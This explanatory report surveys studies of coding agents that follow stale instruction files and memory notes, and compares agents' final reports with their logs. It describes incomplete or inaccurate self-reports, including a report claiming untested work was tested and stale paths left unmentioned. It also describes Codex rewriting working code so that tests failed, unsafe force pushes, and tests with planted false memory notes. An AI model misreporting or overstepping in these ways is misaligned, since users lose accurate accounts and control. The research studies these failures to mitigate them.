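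Reloaded files have an advantage over any summary or excerpt because they show what is on disk now, but they don't show what the agent did. If `train.py` is among the five files and short enough, the agent can see again that the flag is `--lr`. Unless the agent saved the value 3e-4 somewhere, it appeared only in the command, so after compaction it remains in the transcript on disk and, if the model included it, in the summary. A user who expects to need it can type `/compact` with an instruction to keep the exact training command.

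## A test command that no longer works: agents and outdated instruction files

After compaction, Claude Code reloads the main instruction file from disk, word for word. This protects its commands from paraphrase, but also brings back any that no longer work. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, tested how agents handle outdated instructions. They took real instruction files containing a path that the developers had since moved, and had agents fix bugs in the same projects.

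### Three lines that went out of date

Mehtiyev and colleagues searched GitHub for active projects whose AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md still presented an old path as current. The line containing the path had to tell the agent to do something, and the project needed a working test suite. Three lines qualified. Each was correct when the project's maintainers wrote it. Because maintainers wrote the lines, the experiment tests how agents use text they did not write themselves.

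| Project | What the stale line gives | What is true now | Later edits of the file that kept the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow, a Python tool for analysing code | The test command `pytest tests/ifds` | The tests are in `tests/analysis/ifds` | 2 |
| cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models | The location of the file that defines the predictor interface | The interface is in a different file | 13 |
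| aghub, a Rust project | A procedure for adding a component, with the folder for its code | The folder is in a separate package | 4 |

The researchers prepared 22 bugs that the projects' own tests would catch. The agent's prompt contained only the bug report, and Claude Code loaded the instruction file as it normally would. Each task ran in three versions, with the line left stale, corrected or removed. The code was the same in all three. With two models (Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) and five or seven repeats, there were 732 runs in total.

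### One bug fix in pyflow

In one pyflow task, the researchers negated a condition in the code, which made one test fail. Sonnet found and fixed the bug with a search, a read and an edit, whichever version of the instruction file it had. The runs differed only in how Sonnet checked the fix.

With the corrected line, one call ran the tests. With the stale line, Sonnet ran the documented command and shortened the output, in essence like this:

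```
pytest tests/ifds | tail
```

The folder no longer existed, so pytest, the program that finds and runs the tests, ran none and exited with an error. But `tail`, which prints only the last lines of its input, succeeded, and the shell returned `tail`'s exit status instead of pytest's, as it did with `tee` in the earlier training example. The harness therefore recorded a successful call. The output still included a message that no tests had run, and Sonnet needed two more attempts to get the tests to run. The whole job took six calls instead of four, while it took five with no test command in the file.

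Mehtiyev and colleagues chose this task because its runs varied least, so it is tidier than most, but the pattern was common. With the stale line, agents used the old path in 78 of 80 pyflow runs, and Sonnet copied the whole documented command in 35 of its 40. In 64 of the 80 runs, at least one call on the old path ran no tests. Claude Code marked none of these calls as errors because the agents had piped the output through `tail` or `head`. A shell setting can expose such failures. In 16 of the 38 runs where Haiku used the old path, it also discarded error messages, which made the failures harder to see.

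In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the fix ran no tests. This never happened with the corrected line. Anyone who only counted test commands in the log, or looked at their exit status, would have thought those 19 fixes were verified.

### The task decided whether the line mattered

Agents used the outdated folder from aghub's procedure in 55 of 80 runs, but used cog's outdated code location in none of 84. All three lines were in the context from the start, so their presence there cannot explain the difference. Mehtiyev and colleagues attribute it to whether the task led the agent to what the line described.

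Every pyflow task ended with running the tests, and the instruction file gave a command for that. In aghub, whether agents followed the file depended on the bug report. Some reports described the problem only as "some agent descriptor behavior is wrong", and the file's procedure appeared to give the location of the descriptor code. Agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 such runs. Other reports named the faulty function and its current module. Given these, Haiku mostly searched for the function by name and used the old folder in 4 of 20 runs, but Sonnet still used it in 12 of 20.

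The cog bugs were close to the file that had moved, but no task required that file, and agents had found the right one within two calls. The zero therefore shows only that an irrelevant stale line did no visible harm, not that agents are more careful with code locations than with commands. Each kind of line came from a different project with different tasks, so three cases can't show whether the kind of line, the project or the tasks made the difference.

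Agents mentioned the instruction file before first using the old path in only 2 of the 133 runs that used it, so the logs usually show a wrong path with no reason for it. Comparing the versions shows that the outdated line was the reason, since no run with a corrected line used an old path.

Agents sometimes used the old paths even in the versions without the line, so copying wasn't the only source. They used the old pyflow path in one run of 80 and the old aghub folder in 20 of 80. No file named the aghub folder any more, but the agents guessed it from the structure of the code. Some of aghub's 55 stale runs might therefore have gone to the old folder even without the instruction.

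### The cost in calls

Hardly any of this affected whether the agents fixed the bugs. They succeeded in 242 of 244 runs with stale lines, 240 with corrected lines and 242 with the lines removed. In four of the pyflow tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced the same patch, byte for byte. The difference, where there was one, was in the number of tool calls:

| Typical tool calls per run | Stale | Corrected | Removed |
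|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, pyflow | 7.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Haiku, pyflow | 16.0 | 18.2 | 14.0 |
| Sonnet, aghub | 7.9 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Haiku, aghub | 12.4 | 11.2 | 10.5 |

All the comparisons of call counts are exploratory. The clearest difference is on pyflow, where Sonnet made two more calls with the stale command than with the corrected one, an increase of a third. It made more calls in seven of the eight tasks, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero, but not after correcting for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied so much that the effect of the stale command could be anywhere from 18 fewer calls per task to nine more. In aghub, the stale line added about two calls for both models when the bug report was vague and almost none when it named the function.

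Two calls add little work, but the harness loads the same line in every session, so agents may repeat them until someone corrects the line, which takes one edit. Nobody has measured how often ordinary work leads an agent to use such a line, so the total amount of extra work is unknown.

In pyflow, deleting the outdated test command from the instruction file is a poor substitute for correcting it. Sonnet needed as many calls with no test command as with the wrong one, because it had to work out how to run the tests itself.

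### Agents recovered but left the line in place

Agents that used the old path went on to reach the current tests or folder in 130 of 133 runs, typically within two calls. In 98 of those 130 runs, they searched the project first.

Only 21 of the 133 final messages told the user about the outdated path. Sonnet seems to have been more likely to mention it after running into the broken test command late in a run. When the bug report named the function, Sonnet usually ran into the command while checking its fix, and it mentioned the missing folder in 17 of 20 final messages. When the report was vague, Sonnet ran into the command earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned the folder in its final message. The type of report depended on the task, so this comparison is suggestive at best. Haiku mentioned the folder in 3 of 38 runs.

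No final message recommended correcting the line, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Leaving the file alone was reasonable because the prompt asked only for a bug fix. Some of Haiku's messages about other outdated parts of aghub's file gave that reason. Leaving the problem out of the final message is harder to justify, since the next agent will run into the same line.

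Other models may disclose more. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) withheld all the facts that a set of edits required. Claude Opus stopped and reported the missing file in all eight trials, while GPT-5 in Codex never did and confidently made a wrong edit each time.

### When the instruction file and the code disagree

An agent that uses an old path soon gets an error or an empty result, but following an outdated coding convention usually causes no error because code in either style runs. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and the existing code followed another. In one project, the file prescribed `print` for status messages, while all the existing code used `logging`, Python's standard module for recording events.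 Each convention appeared in the instruction file in some projects and in the code in others, so a model's general preference for `logging`, for example, couldn't explain the results.

Claude Code (running Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Sol) then added a feature that required four or five such choices. They followed the file in 90.1% of the 720 choices and the code in 4.2%.

The agents got the right information by opening files, but gave it less weight than the instruction. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final message in 79 of 80 runs, yet followed the instruction file in 86.2% of its choices in those runs. In one message, it described four existing modules as going against CLAUDE.md, as if the code were at fault. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs, it changed working code to fit the instruction file, and in 17 of those the original tests no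 longer passed.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two kinds of text reach the model. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md into a user message and adds that the model "MUST follow" the instructions "exactly as written". Code arrives later, as the result of a tool call. Developers train models to rank users' instructions above text returned by tools, so that a sentence hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The same training could lead a model to favor an outdated line in CLAUDE.md over the code that contradicts it.

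The emphatic wording can't be the whole explanation. Codex wraps AGENTS.md in a tag that marks it as instructions, without the order to obey, yet it followed the file more often than Claude Code did (93.9% against 86.4%). Xu and Wu didn't test the explanation directly by delivering the same outdated line as a tool result and checking whether the agents followed it less often.

### A one-sentence fix and its possible harm

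One remedy tested was a sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to every project. When documentation and existing code disagreed, the agent was to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and report each inconsistency at the end.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code, Claude Code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Choices that followed the code, Codex | 0.8% | 88.3% |
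| Codex runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests, both agents | 89.4% | 100% |

Both agents also reported conflicts in all 160 runs with the sentence. This is a large effect for one line, but the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. Xu and Wu didn't measure the sentence's effect when the file is right and the code is outdated.

In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 184 rules about which parts of a project may import which. At least 33 were already false when they were written, usually because older code broke them. Some of these described a change in progress. One file had a rule against importing the interface library MUI because the team was removing it, but the project still contained 132 such imports. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence might well follow the existing code and add another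 MUI import.

An agent also can't easily tell whether an instruction file is out of date or describes a change that developers still plan to make. A file that prescribes `print` in a project full of `logging` could be either. An agent that has only the file and the current code can reasonably follow the file, and the file counts as "stale" partly because of how the experiment was designed. Ghimire and Damian suggest that developers write down the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. Few of the files in their study included this information.

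When a convention is outdated, deleting it can be better than leaving it. Mohammadi and colleagues found that agents chose the better form in 100% of decisions with a correct written standard, 33% with no standard, and 0% with a standard that prescribed the worse practice. Without a standard, agents could still learn something from the surrounding code. Sonnet had no such examples to imitate when the pyflow test command was missing, which may be why deleting the command didn't reduce the number of calls it made.

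### Instruction files that agents write

People designed or wrote the stale lines in both experiments, but agents write instruction files too. Several harnesses have a command, often `/init`, that makes the agent inspect a project and draft one. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested such files with four agents on two sets of Python tasks, 300 from SWE-bench and 138 from 12 less popular projects whose developers had committed their own instruction files.

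The agents' own files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on average on SWE-bench and by 2% on the newer tasks, though both changes could be chance. They also raised the cost by 20% and 23%, respectively. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could also be chance, but they did significantly better than the agents' files. They raised the cost by up to 19%.

The extra cost came partly from agents following the instructions in the files. When a file mentioned `uv`, a program for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Part of that gap is probably because projects whose files mention `uv` are more likely to use it. Agents with instruction files also ran more tests and read more files. Most of the generated instruction files included an overview of the project's folders, but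 the overview didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

We can't tell from these results how accurate model-written commands are. The agents generated each file from the code as it stood just before the task, so nothing had time to go stale. Gloaguen and colleagues also measured task success, not whether individual lines were correct. The models, which include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are older than those in the stale-file experiments.

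Studies disagree on how well model-written skills work. In *SkillsBench* (2026), an agent wrote skills for a task without trying to solve it, and a fresh agent then used them. Agents with these skills scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points below agents with none, while curated skills added 18.2 to 24.8 points. But *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that model-written skills often did better than handcrafted ones. In that comparison each model answered in a single call, so it couldn't waste time running a command that didn't exist.

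Testing and revising a draft instruction file seems to improve it. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, Shepard and Albrecht (2026) had a model generate practice problems for a project, attempt them with its own guidance, judge the answers and edit the guidance accordingly. The refined guidance beat both no guidance and an unrefined, model-generated file. However, the model used no tools during refinement, so it never ran the commands in the guidance. Shepard and Albrecht also warn that guidance tuned for one model can worsen another's performance.

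A generated file can also leave out the details that make an instruction useful. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared 278 sections that GPT-4o-mini was supposed to write with the developers' own versions. The model preserved everything the developers meant in 19.4% of the sections, preserved part of it in 61.2%, and omitted the remaining sections. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so current agents may do much better.

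None of these studies tracks what happens in later sessions when a model-written file contains a wrong command. The skill containing `npx react-codeshift` is still the clearest example of a model writing a wrong command into a file.

### How common stale references are

The most quoted figure comes from Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*. They used an existing checker to find references in instruction files to functions, files and libraries that were in the code when developers first committed the instruction file but had since disappeared. The checker flagged at least one such reference in 23.0% of 356 projects, but only 230 of 18,048 references overall (1.27%). One of the two researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and found that only 32 were clearly stale. The checker also missed references that developers added after the first version,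 so the true rate could be higher or lower. Treude and Baltes treat 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate.

Ghimire and Damian give a better estimate for paths. They extracted 41,090 paths from instruction files in more than 3,000 projects and couldn't find 5.3% of them in the code. In a manually reviewed sample of the missing paths, only 42% were real errors. The others were mostly examples, generated files or paths outside the project. The estimated error rate is therefore 0.053 × 0.42, or about 2.2%. The rate for READMEs in the same projects is 3.5%, but the researchers consider the difference too small to draw a conclusion from.

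Of the real errors, 56% were wrong from the start, including references to folders that a team planned but never built and to files that seemed invented. The other 44% had become outdated, like the pyflow command. About a quarter of the instruction files were added in commits with traces of a coding agent. In those files 4.9% of paths were missing, compared with 5.5% in the others, so there is no sign that agents' files are worse. But a trace doesn't prove that the agent wrote the file, and Ghimire and Damian didn't estimate the share of real errors separately for each group.

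About one path in a hundred went stale each month. At that rate, a file with nine paths, the median for a project, would get roughly one stale path a year. The real number is probably lower for an older file, because most of the paths that went stale did so within a month of being written. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of stale paths, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The rest tended to stay, and had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. The three lines in the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues are of this persistent kind.

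Neither survey ran the commands in the files or checked their flags, but indirect evidence suggests that many files get little attention. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 of 100 popular projects had never changed their instruction file after creating it, though the projects kept changing. Shanto and colleagues found only one recorded modification for 40.4% of the files they analysed. These counts are a rough guide to how many files are out of date, because an untouched file can still be correct and cog's stale line survived 13 edits.

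Different agents can also get different commands when a project has several instruction files. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections and found that 16.1% diverged. In Dawarich, an application for recording location history, agents following AGENTS.md check JavaScript formatting with `npx prettier --check app/javascript`, while those following CLAUDE.md must run `npx @biomejs/biome check --write`. The difference may be deliberate, but only the second command changes files.

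Makers of coding agents have this problem too. Xu and Wu found that an AGENTS.md file in Codex's own repository had contained, for 24 days, an instruction to update a document that no longer existed. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes another OpenAI project, in which Codex wrote all the code and the first AGENTS.md. Lopopolo writes that a single large instruction file "rots instantly". The team cut theirs to about 100 lines that point to other documents, added automatic checks on those documents, and set an agent to look for outdated text and propose corrections. Lopopolo gives no error rates from before or after the change.

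Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest a simpler check, which they haven't tested. When the harness loads an instruction file, it would flag any path in the file that doesn't exist. This would have caught `tests/ifds` before the agent started work, but it would not catch a wrong flag, such as `--learning-rate` in a project whose script accepts only `--lr`.

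## Memory notes checked against the code: GitHub Copilot and Claude Code

Memory notes, which an agent saves for later sessions, go out of date just as instruction files do. The agent usually writes them, and nobody has to review them before the next session relies on them. GitHub Copilot stores each note about a project with references to the code that supports it, and prompts the agent to reread that code before using the note. Claude Code dates each note and, according to published readings of its prompts, tells the model to check any file or function it names.

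### The life of a Copilot note

GitHub (2026) released Copilot's memory as a public preview in January and turned it on by default for individual subscribers in March. Copilot's cloud agent, code reviewer and command-line agent all share the same notes. According to GitHub's documentation, a note about a project can hold a coding convention, an architectural decision or a build command.

An agent saves a note with a tool call when it finds something likely to matter in later tasks. In the worked example in GitHub's *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, the reviewer sees a developer change the same version number in three files. It saves a note like this one, shortened here:

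```
fact:       The API version has to be the same in the client, the server and the docs.
citations:  docs/api-reference.md:37
            src/client/sdk/constants.ts:12
            server/routes/api.go:8
```

Each citation is a file and a line number. Later sessions handle the note as follows:

1. At the start of a session, the harness adds the project's most recent notes to the prompt.
2. Before the agent applies a note, it is supposed to open the cited lines on the current branch (the version of the project it is working on) and judge whether they support the fact.
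3. If they do, the agent can vote for the note. If they contradict it or no longer exist, the agent can vote against it and store a corrected replacement.
4. GitHub deletes a note that goes unused for 28 days. A successful check and use can restart the count.

Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* describes the voting as part of the system as of November 2026. In January, agents instead refreshed a confirmed note's date by storing the note again.

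GitHub considered running a separate service to clean up the notes in the background, but decided that it would be expensive and that agents would still have to compare notes with the code when using them, because a project can have many branches. For example, an agent may learn a logging convention on a branch that developers later abandon. Copilot can keep that note and relies on the check to reject it wherever the current code doesn't support it. The check takes a few file reads, which added no significant delay in GitHub's own testing.

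Unused notes expire after 28 days, whether or not they are wrong. If notes about paths go stale as slowly as the paths in Ghimire and Damian's survey, most of those that expire are still correct. A wrong note can last as long as agents keep approving it. Telling Copilot to forget a note only adds a vote against it, so someone with administrator access has to delete it in the project's settings.

### What GitHub tested

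GitHub was most worried about notes that were outdated, wrong or planted by an attacker. Its team tested agents by adding notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. GitHub reports that in all test cases, the agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the notes. The post doesn't include the number of cases or the model's name. These false notes were easy to catch because an agent that opened the citations would find nothing to support them. A false note that cites a relevant line would be a harder test.

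Copilot Memory's design can't guarantee that "stale or inaccurate context is never used", although GitHub promised this in March in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). The check is an instruction to a language model, and GitHub describes no mechanism that blocks a note the agent hasn't checked.

GitHub also ran A/B tests of Copilot with and without memory in developers' everyday work. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed changes) with memory and 83% without. Feedback on the reviewer's comments was positive 77% of the time with memory and 75% without. Both differences had p-values below 0.00001, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate test on past pull requests, GitHub deliberately included many notes from abandoned branches. Memory still raised the reviewer's precision (the share of its comments that were right)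 by 3% and its recall (the share of problems it found) by 4%.

These are good results for memory as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of checking citations. Isolating it would take a third group of agents that had the notes but no instruction to check them. Merge rates are also a loose measure of whether commands are exactly right, because a developer can merge a pull request without running every command in it.

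### Wrong notes that pass the check

A cited line can stay the same while its meaning changes. Suppose a Copilot note tells agents to leave out `--lr` when they want the usual learning rate of 3e-4. The note cites line 41 of `train.py`:

```
parser.add_argument("--lr", type=float, default=BASE_LR)
```

`BASE_LR` is set in `config.py`. If a developer changes it there to 1e-4, line 41 stays the same and the training command still runs, but at a third of the intended learning rate. An agent will notice the change if it looks up `BASE_LR`, but not if it only confirms that line 41 still sets a default.

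*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) describes a memory designed for this problem. The memory finds where a name such as `BASE_LR` is defined and stores a digest, a short fingerprint of the value there. If the value changes, the digest no longer matches and the memory withdraws the claim. Hsu and colleagues tested it on seven generated projects, each with 96 behaviours that an agent had supposedly verified before the code changed. Agents had to classify each earlier claim as unaffected, affected or unprovable, where "unprovable" meant that the new code needed to settle the claim was unavailable.

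Agents running Claude Haiku, a smaller model, did better with the digests than with ordinary prose notes in all seven projects (p = 0.0156, the lowest possible for this test with seven pairs). With Claude Sonnet, agents using the digests got everything right, but agents without them often did too, so the difference wasn't significant. The larger model could apparently work out much of the same information from the code during the session.

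*MemTrace* (2026) uses a simpler design, which ties each note to whole files and marks the note's evidence as invalid when one of them changes. This design would miss the change to `config.py` if the note were tied only to `train.py`. It also produces many false alarms. In the projects built by Hsu and colleagues, checking whole files flagged about 88 of the 96 behaviours, although the changes had affected only about 17.

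Copilot's line numbers are more precise but go out of date more easily. If someone adds an import at the top of `train.py`, the definition of `--lr` moves to line 42, and the citation points to the wrong line although the note is still true. The published note format doesn't include the text of the cited line, so the agent has to work out what the citation was meant to show. This is easy when the flag has moved down one line, and harder after a large rewrite.

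Other notes are correct only on some machines. In the earlier t-SNE example, a note might tell agents to use `max_iter` instead of `n_iter` and cite a line of the project that does. On a machine with an older version of scikit-learn, the citation would still support the note, but the call would fail. This mistake at least causes an error, unlike the changed learning rate. Copilot can run into these version differences because it shares project notes with everyone who uses memory in that project, including people running the command-line agent on their own computers. Running `pip show scikit-learn` would give the installed version, which the project's code can't establish.

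Some facts have no code to cite. The evidence that the run in `runs/a7` used a learning rate of 3e-4 is in the log, not the code. An agent could cite the line that defines `--lr`, but that only shows that the flag exists. Personal preferences have no code to cite either, so GitHub lets those notes cite the user's own words, and Copilot uses its "best judgment" to decide whether the preference still applies. A quotation is much weaker evidence of what the user wants now than of what they wanted when they said it.

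Even GitHub's own example is ambiguous. The note is a rule that the version numbers must match, but the three cited lines show only that they do match. If a later agent finds v2.1.5 in one file and v2.1.4 in the others, the team may have dropped the rule, or the mismatch may equally be the bug that the note is meant to prevent. If it is the bug, an agent that "corrects" the note removes the warning just when it is needed.

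### Claude Code's dated notes

Claude Code gained automatic memory in February 2026. At launch, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code now remembers your fixes, your preferences, and your project quirks*, it recorded debugging patterns and project context along with preferred ways of working. The current documentation from Anthropic lists four kinds of note:

- the user's role, expertise and preferences
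- corrections from the user and approaches the user has confirmed
- ongoing work, deadlines and decisions that the code and its history don't show
- places to find outside information, such as an issue tracker

Claude is not supposed to save notes on anything it can work out from the code, including file paths and debugging fixes. This avoids many stale notes, and an agent that needs a path has to look for it. But users can ask Claude to remember practical details. Anthropic's examples include always using `pnpm` instead of `npm` (both install JavaScript packages) and the fact that a project's tests need a local database.

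Each note is a separate text file on the user's machine. The harness loads the start of an index file, MEMORY.md, in every session, and the model opens individual notes when it needs them. If the model makes the index longer than the harness will load, the harness returns an error with an instruction to rewrite it.

The harness also records when the model last wrote each note, so that the model can judge in a later session how current the note is. Notes stay until the user or Claude edits or deletes them, but Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period, so a note that the run in `runs/a7` used 3e-4 can outlast the log entry that would confirm it.

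Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe citations in these notes or give the exact rule for checking the notes. The most dependable outside source is *Claude Code System Prompts*, an index of prompts that the software company Piebald extracts from each release of the program. For the release of 22 June 2026, it lists a short prompt on stale memory, which Piebald summarises as an instruction to verify notes against the current files and delete any that conflict with them.

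*Temporal Freshness & Verification*, a machine-generated guide to the program's code, gives more detailed wording. The model should "check the file exists" if a note names a file, and "grep for it" (search the project's text) if a note names a function. The guide labels this excerpt as simplified, so the full prompt may cover other things, such as flags. Anthropic may also have changed the rule since. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports that the company found it could delete many constraints in Claude Code's instructions and rely more on the model's judgement.

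According to the same guide, the harness counts the full days since a note last changed and, from the second day, adds a reminder that the note may be outdated. Age is a rough indicator of whether a note is true. A note written today gets no warning even if someone has since renamed the file it mentions, and rewording an old note resets its age even if nobody checks its facts.

### A citation or an instruction to look again

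With Copilot's citation, a later agent knows where to start looking even when the fact itself names no file. Under Claude Code's reported rule, the agent has only the note's wording to search with, which works well for a note that names a function but poorly for one that gives only a learning rate. A search can also appear to confirm a note that is wrong. If a note wrongly lists `--learning-rate` as a flag of `train.py`, a search of the whole project might find that flag in `evaluate.py`.

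But a citation can also lead an agent to stop searching too early. In the `BASE_LR` example, an agent given a line number might stop at line 41, while one told to verify the fact against the current code might continue to `config.py`. Both products let the model decide when to stop. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, takes an approach similar to Claude Code's. In its published memory prompt, LangChain warns the model that stored text "may be outdated, incorrect" and tells it to prefer what it finds in files and through tools.

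Piebald's index and the guide show what the prompt contains, but not how often the model follows it. Tests of other memory systems suggest that agents often don't reconsider their notes. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five separate memory systems with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code, using notes from earlier tasks in the same project. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, it solved 35.3% without memory and 40.4% with one system, A-Mem. That net increase of 5.1 points consisted of an 11.4-point gain from newly solved tasks and a 6.3-point loss from tasks it would otherwise have solved. When the history also included unrelated tasks, the gain fell to 10.4 points and the loss rose to 7.6. Some of this is probably variation between runs, but the researchers examined the new failures and found that agents had mainly reused notes without reassessing whether they applied.

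### StateWise: correcting the note before the action

Agents also keep relying on old facts in everyday work. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real coding sessions and found 40 probable cases where an agent kept acting on earlier information despite evidence against it, and a failure, a user correction or an unsafe change followed. A model picked out the cases, so the number is approximate. The paper's remedy is a program that runs after the agent decides to change something and before the change is made.

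StateWise first works out which notes influenced the decision. It changes or removes one note at a time, has the model plan again, and compares the result with the original proposal. If P is the action that the model proposes, the test is:

```
note r matters if   P(task, notes with r changed or removed)  ≠  P(task, notes)
```

StateWise needs to check a note only if removing it changes the proposed training command. For example, it may need to check a note about the learning rate but not one about indentation.

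In one StateWise example, a stored note records that a branch is unprotected, and the agent proposes a force push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. StateWise looks up the branch's current settings, finds that the branch is protected and corrects the note. The agent then plans again and opens a pull request instead. When StateWise corrects a note, it keeps the old value and the evidence for the correction with the new note. For a fact that no tool can look up, such as what the developer wants, it asks a specific question. If a note that matters remains unresolved, StateWise stops the action.

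StateWise handles two of the cases where Copilot's citations fail, because it can query an installed version and ask about a preference. It could catch the changed `BASE_LR` only if its check looked up the final value.

Peng and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.6-sol on 150 coding tasks. In 125 of them the agent had to do something, and in 25 the correct response was to stop. Each task depended on one stored note, which they left correct, made wrong or removed:

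| The note the task depends on | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Deleting the incorrect note prevented most unsafe actions but barely helped the agent finish its work, much as with pyflow's outdated test command. Letting a note expire also does little to help an agent finish work that depends on the fact.

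Agents with StateWise and a wrong note did better than agents with a correct note and no StateWise, so correcting the note can't explain the whole gain. StateWise also gets answers from a simulated developer and checks other notes that influence the action. Giving some StateWise agents a correct note and others a wrong one, then comparing their results, would measure the effect of the repair alone more fairly.

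The experiment also included a condition close to Claude Code's reported rule. Peng and colleagues told the agent to inspect the current project and refresh its information, but let it choose when to do this and what to look at. It did so in only 105 of 150 runs, had a correct and safe outcome in 42.0%, and took an unsafe action in 15.3%. StateWise scored 88.7% in the same comparison. This gives reason to doubt that a general reminder is enough, but Claude Code's reported rule is more specific about what to check, and Peng and colleagues didn't test Claude Code's memory.

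A correction also has to last beyond the session in which it is made. In 32 sequences of four tasks, Peng and colleagues started with a wrong note and cleared everything except the memory between tasks. After StateWise had a chance to repair the note in the first task, agents completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly, compared with 1.0% when the note stayed wrong and 91.7% when it was correct from the start. With no memory, they completed none, so these tasks were evidently impossible without the stored fact. Most commands and paths are easier to recover, because the agent can read the script or list the folder.

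Tests that removed parts of StateWise are harder to interpret. Without the step that checks whether notes are valid, the score fell by 78.7 percentage points, to well below that of an agent with no help. The remaining parts blocked every task that required an action. The drop shows that StateWise can't work without that step, but it exaggerates how much the step adds to an ordinary agent.

Each test had only one faulty note, but a real memory can hold several that conflict. The repeated planning requires extra model calls before the agent acts, while Copilot's check needs only a few file reads. StateWise also needs a description of each tool that specifies which kinds of note can affect which parts of a command, and how to check them. For `train.py`, someone would have to specify that a note about the learning rate affects `--lr`, and where to look up the current value.

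## Final reports compared with the log of what the agent ran

A wrong self-report misleads the user straight away, and many users read little else. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who oversaw their agents mainly through spot checks and rules of thumb. The paper's own study compares self-reports with logs from 5,851 sessions, which contain 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers recorded while working on their own projects. About 83% used Claude Code.

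### Turning a plan, a log and a report into comparable lists

An agent often states a plan before it acts. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' plans with their logs and self-reports. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the plans into steps and the self-reports into claims. They then assigned every step, logged tool call and claim to one of six types, such as READ (open or search files), WRITE (create or edit files) and EXECUTE (run a command or test).

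In an invented example, an agent plans to read `train.py`, rename a flag in it and run the tests. It reads and edits the script, then reads and edits the README, and stops without running the tests. It reports, "Updated `train.py` and ran the tests."

```
plan:     READ   WRITE   EXECUTE
log:      READ   WRITE   READ   WRITE
report:   WRITE  EXECUTE
```

The study's first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

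```
omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)
```

In the example, the claim about `train.py` matches one action and the claim about the tests matches none, so omission is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Across 5,115 real sessions, omission averaged 90.6%, which means the reports referred to about one action in eleven.

That omission rate depends heavily on the lengths of the session and the report. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so "Updated `train.py`" accounts for a single edit even if the agent edited the file ten times. Four claims can therefore cover at most four of 59 actions, so at least 93% count as omitted however good the report is. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich consider their figure conservative because the model that matched many of the claims accepted too many matches, but the limit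 of one action per claim raises the figure.

They also gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the report alone and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. The lists scored an average of 0.20 and a median of 0.14 on F1, which combines how much of the list was right with how much of the log it covered. Short lists score low on this measure too, even when they contain no errors. A list with four correct actions out of 59 would score 2 × 4/(4 + 59), or 0.13.

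### Whether leaving things out is a fault

A report that mentioned all 59 actions would be as long as the log and no easier to read. Most of those actions are file reads and searches that the user doesn't need to know about. If the README agent's report contained only the exact training command, its omission would be 98%, but it would include everything someone needs to repeat the run. A report that listed thirty file reads and left out the command would have much lower omission but wouldn't help anyone repeat the run.

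The omission measure weights every action equally, so an unreported text search counts as much as an unreported forced push. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 tool calls that matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as forced pushes and recursive deletions. They don't give the number of these calls that appeared in the reports, which would be more useful than the overall average.

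There is weak evidence that omissions matter. The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's lines, after adjusting for the length of the session and the report. This difference is less than one extra omitted action in a typical session.

Whether an omission is harmful depends on what the reader would have done with the information. A user who learns that the tests never ran can run them. The agents that found an outdated test path left it out of their final messages, so an agent in the next session would have to find it again.

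### Reports that resemble the plan

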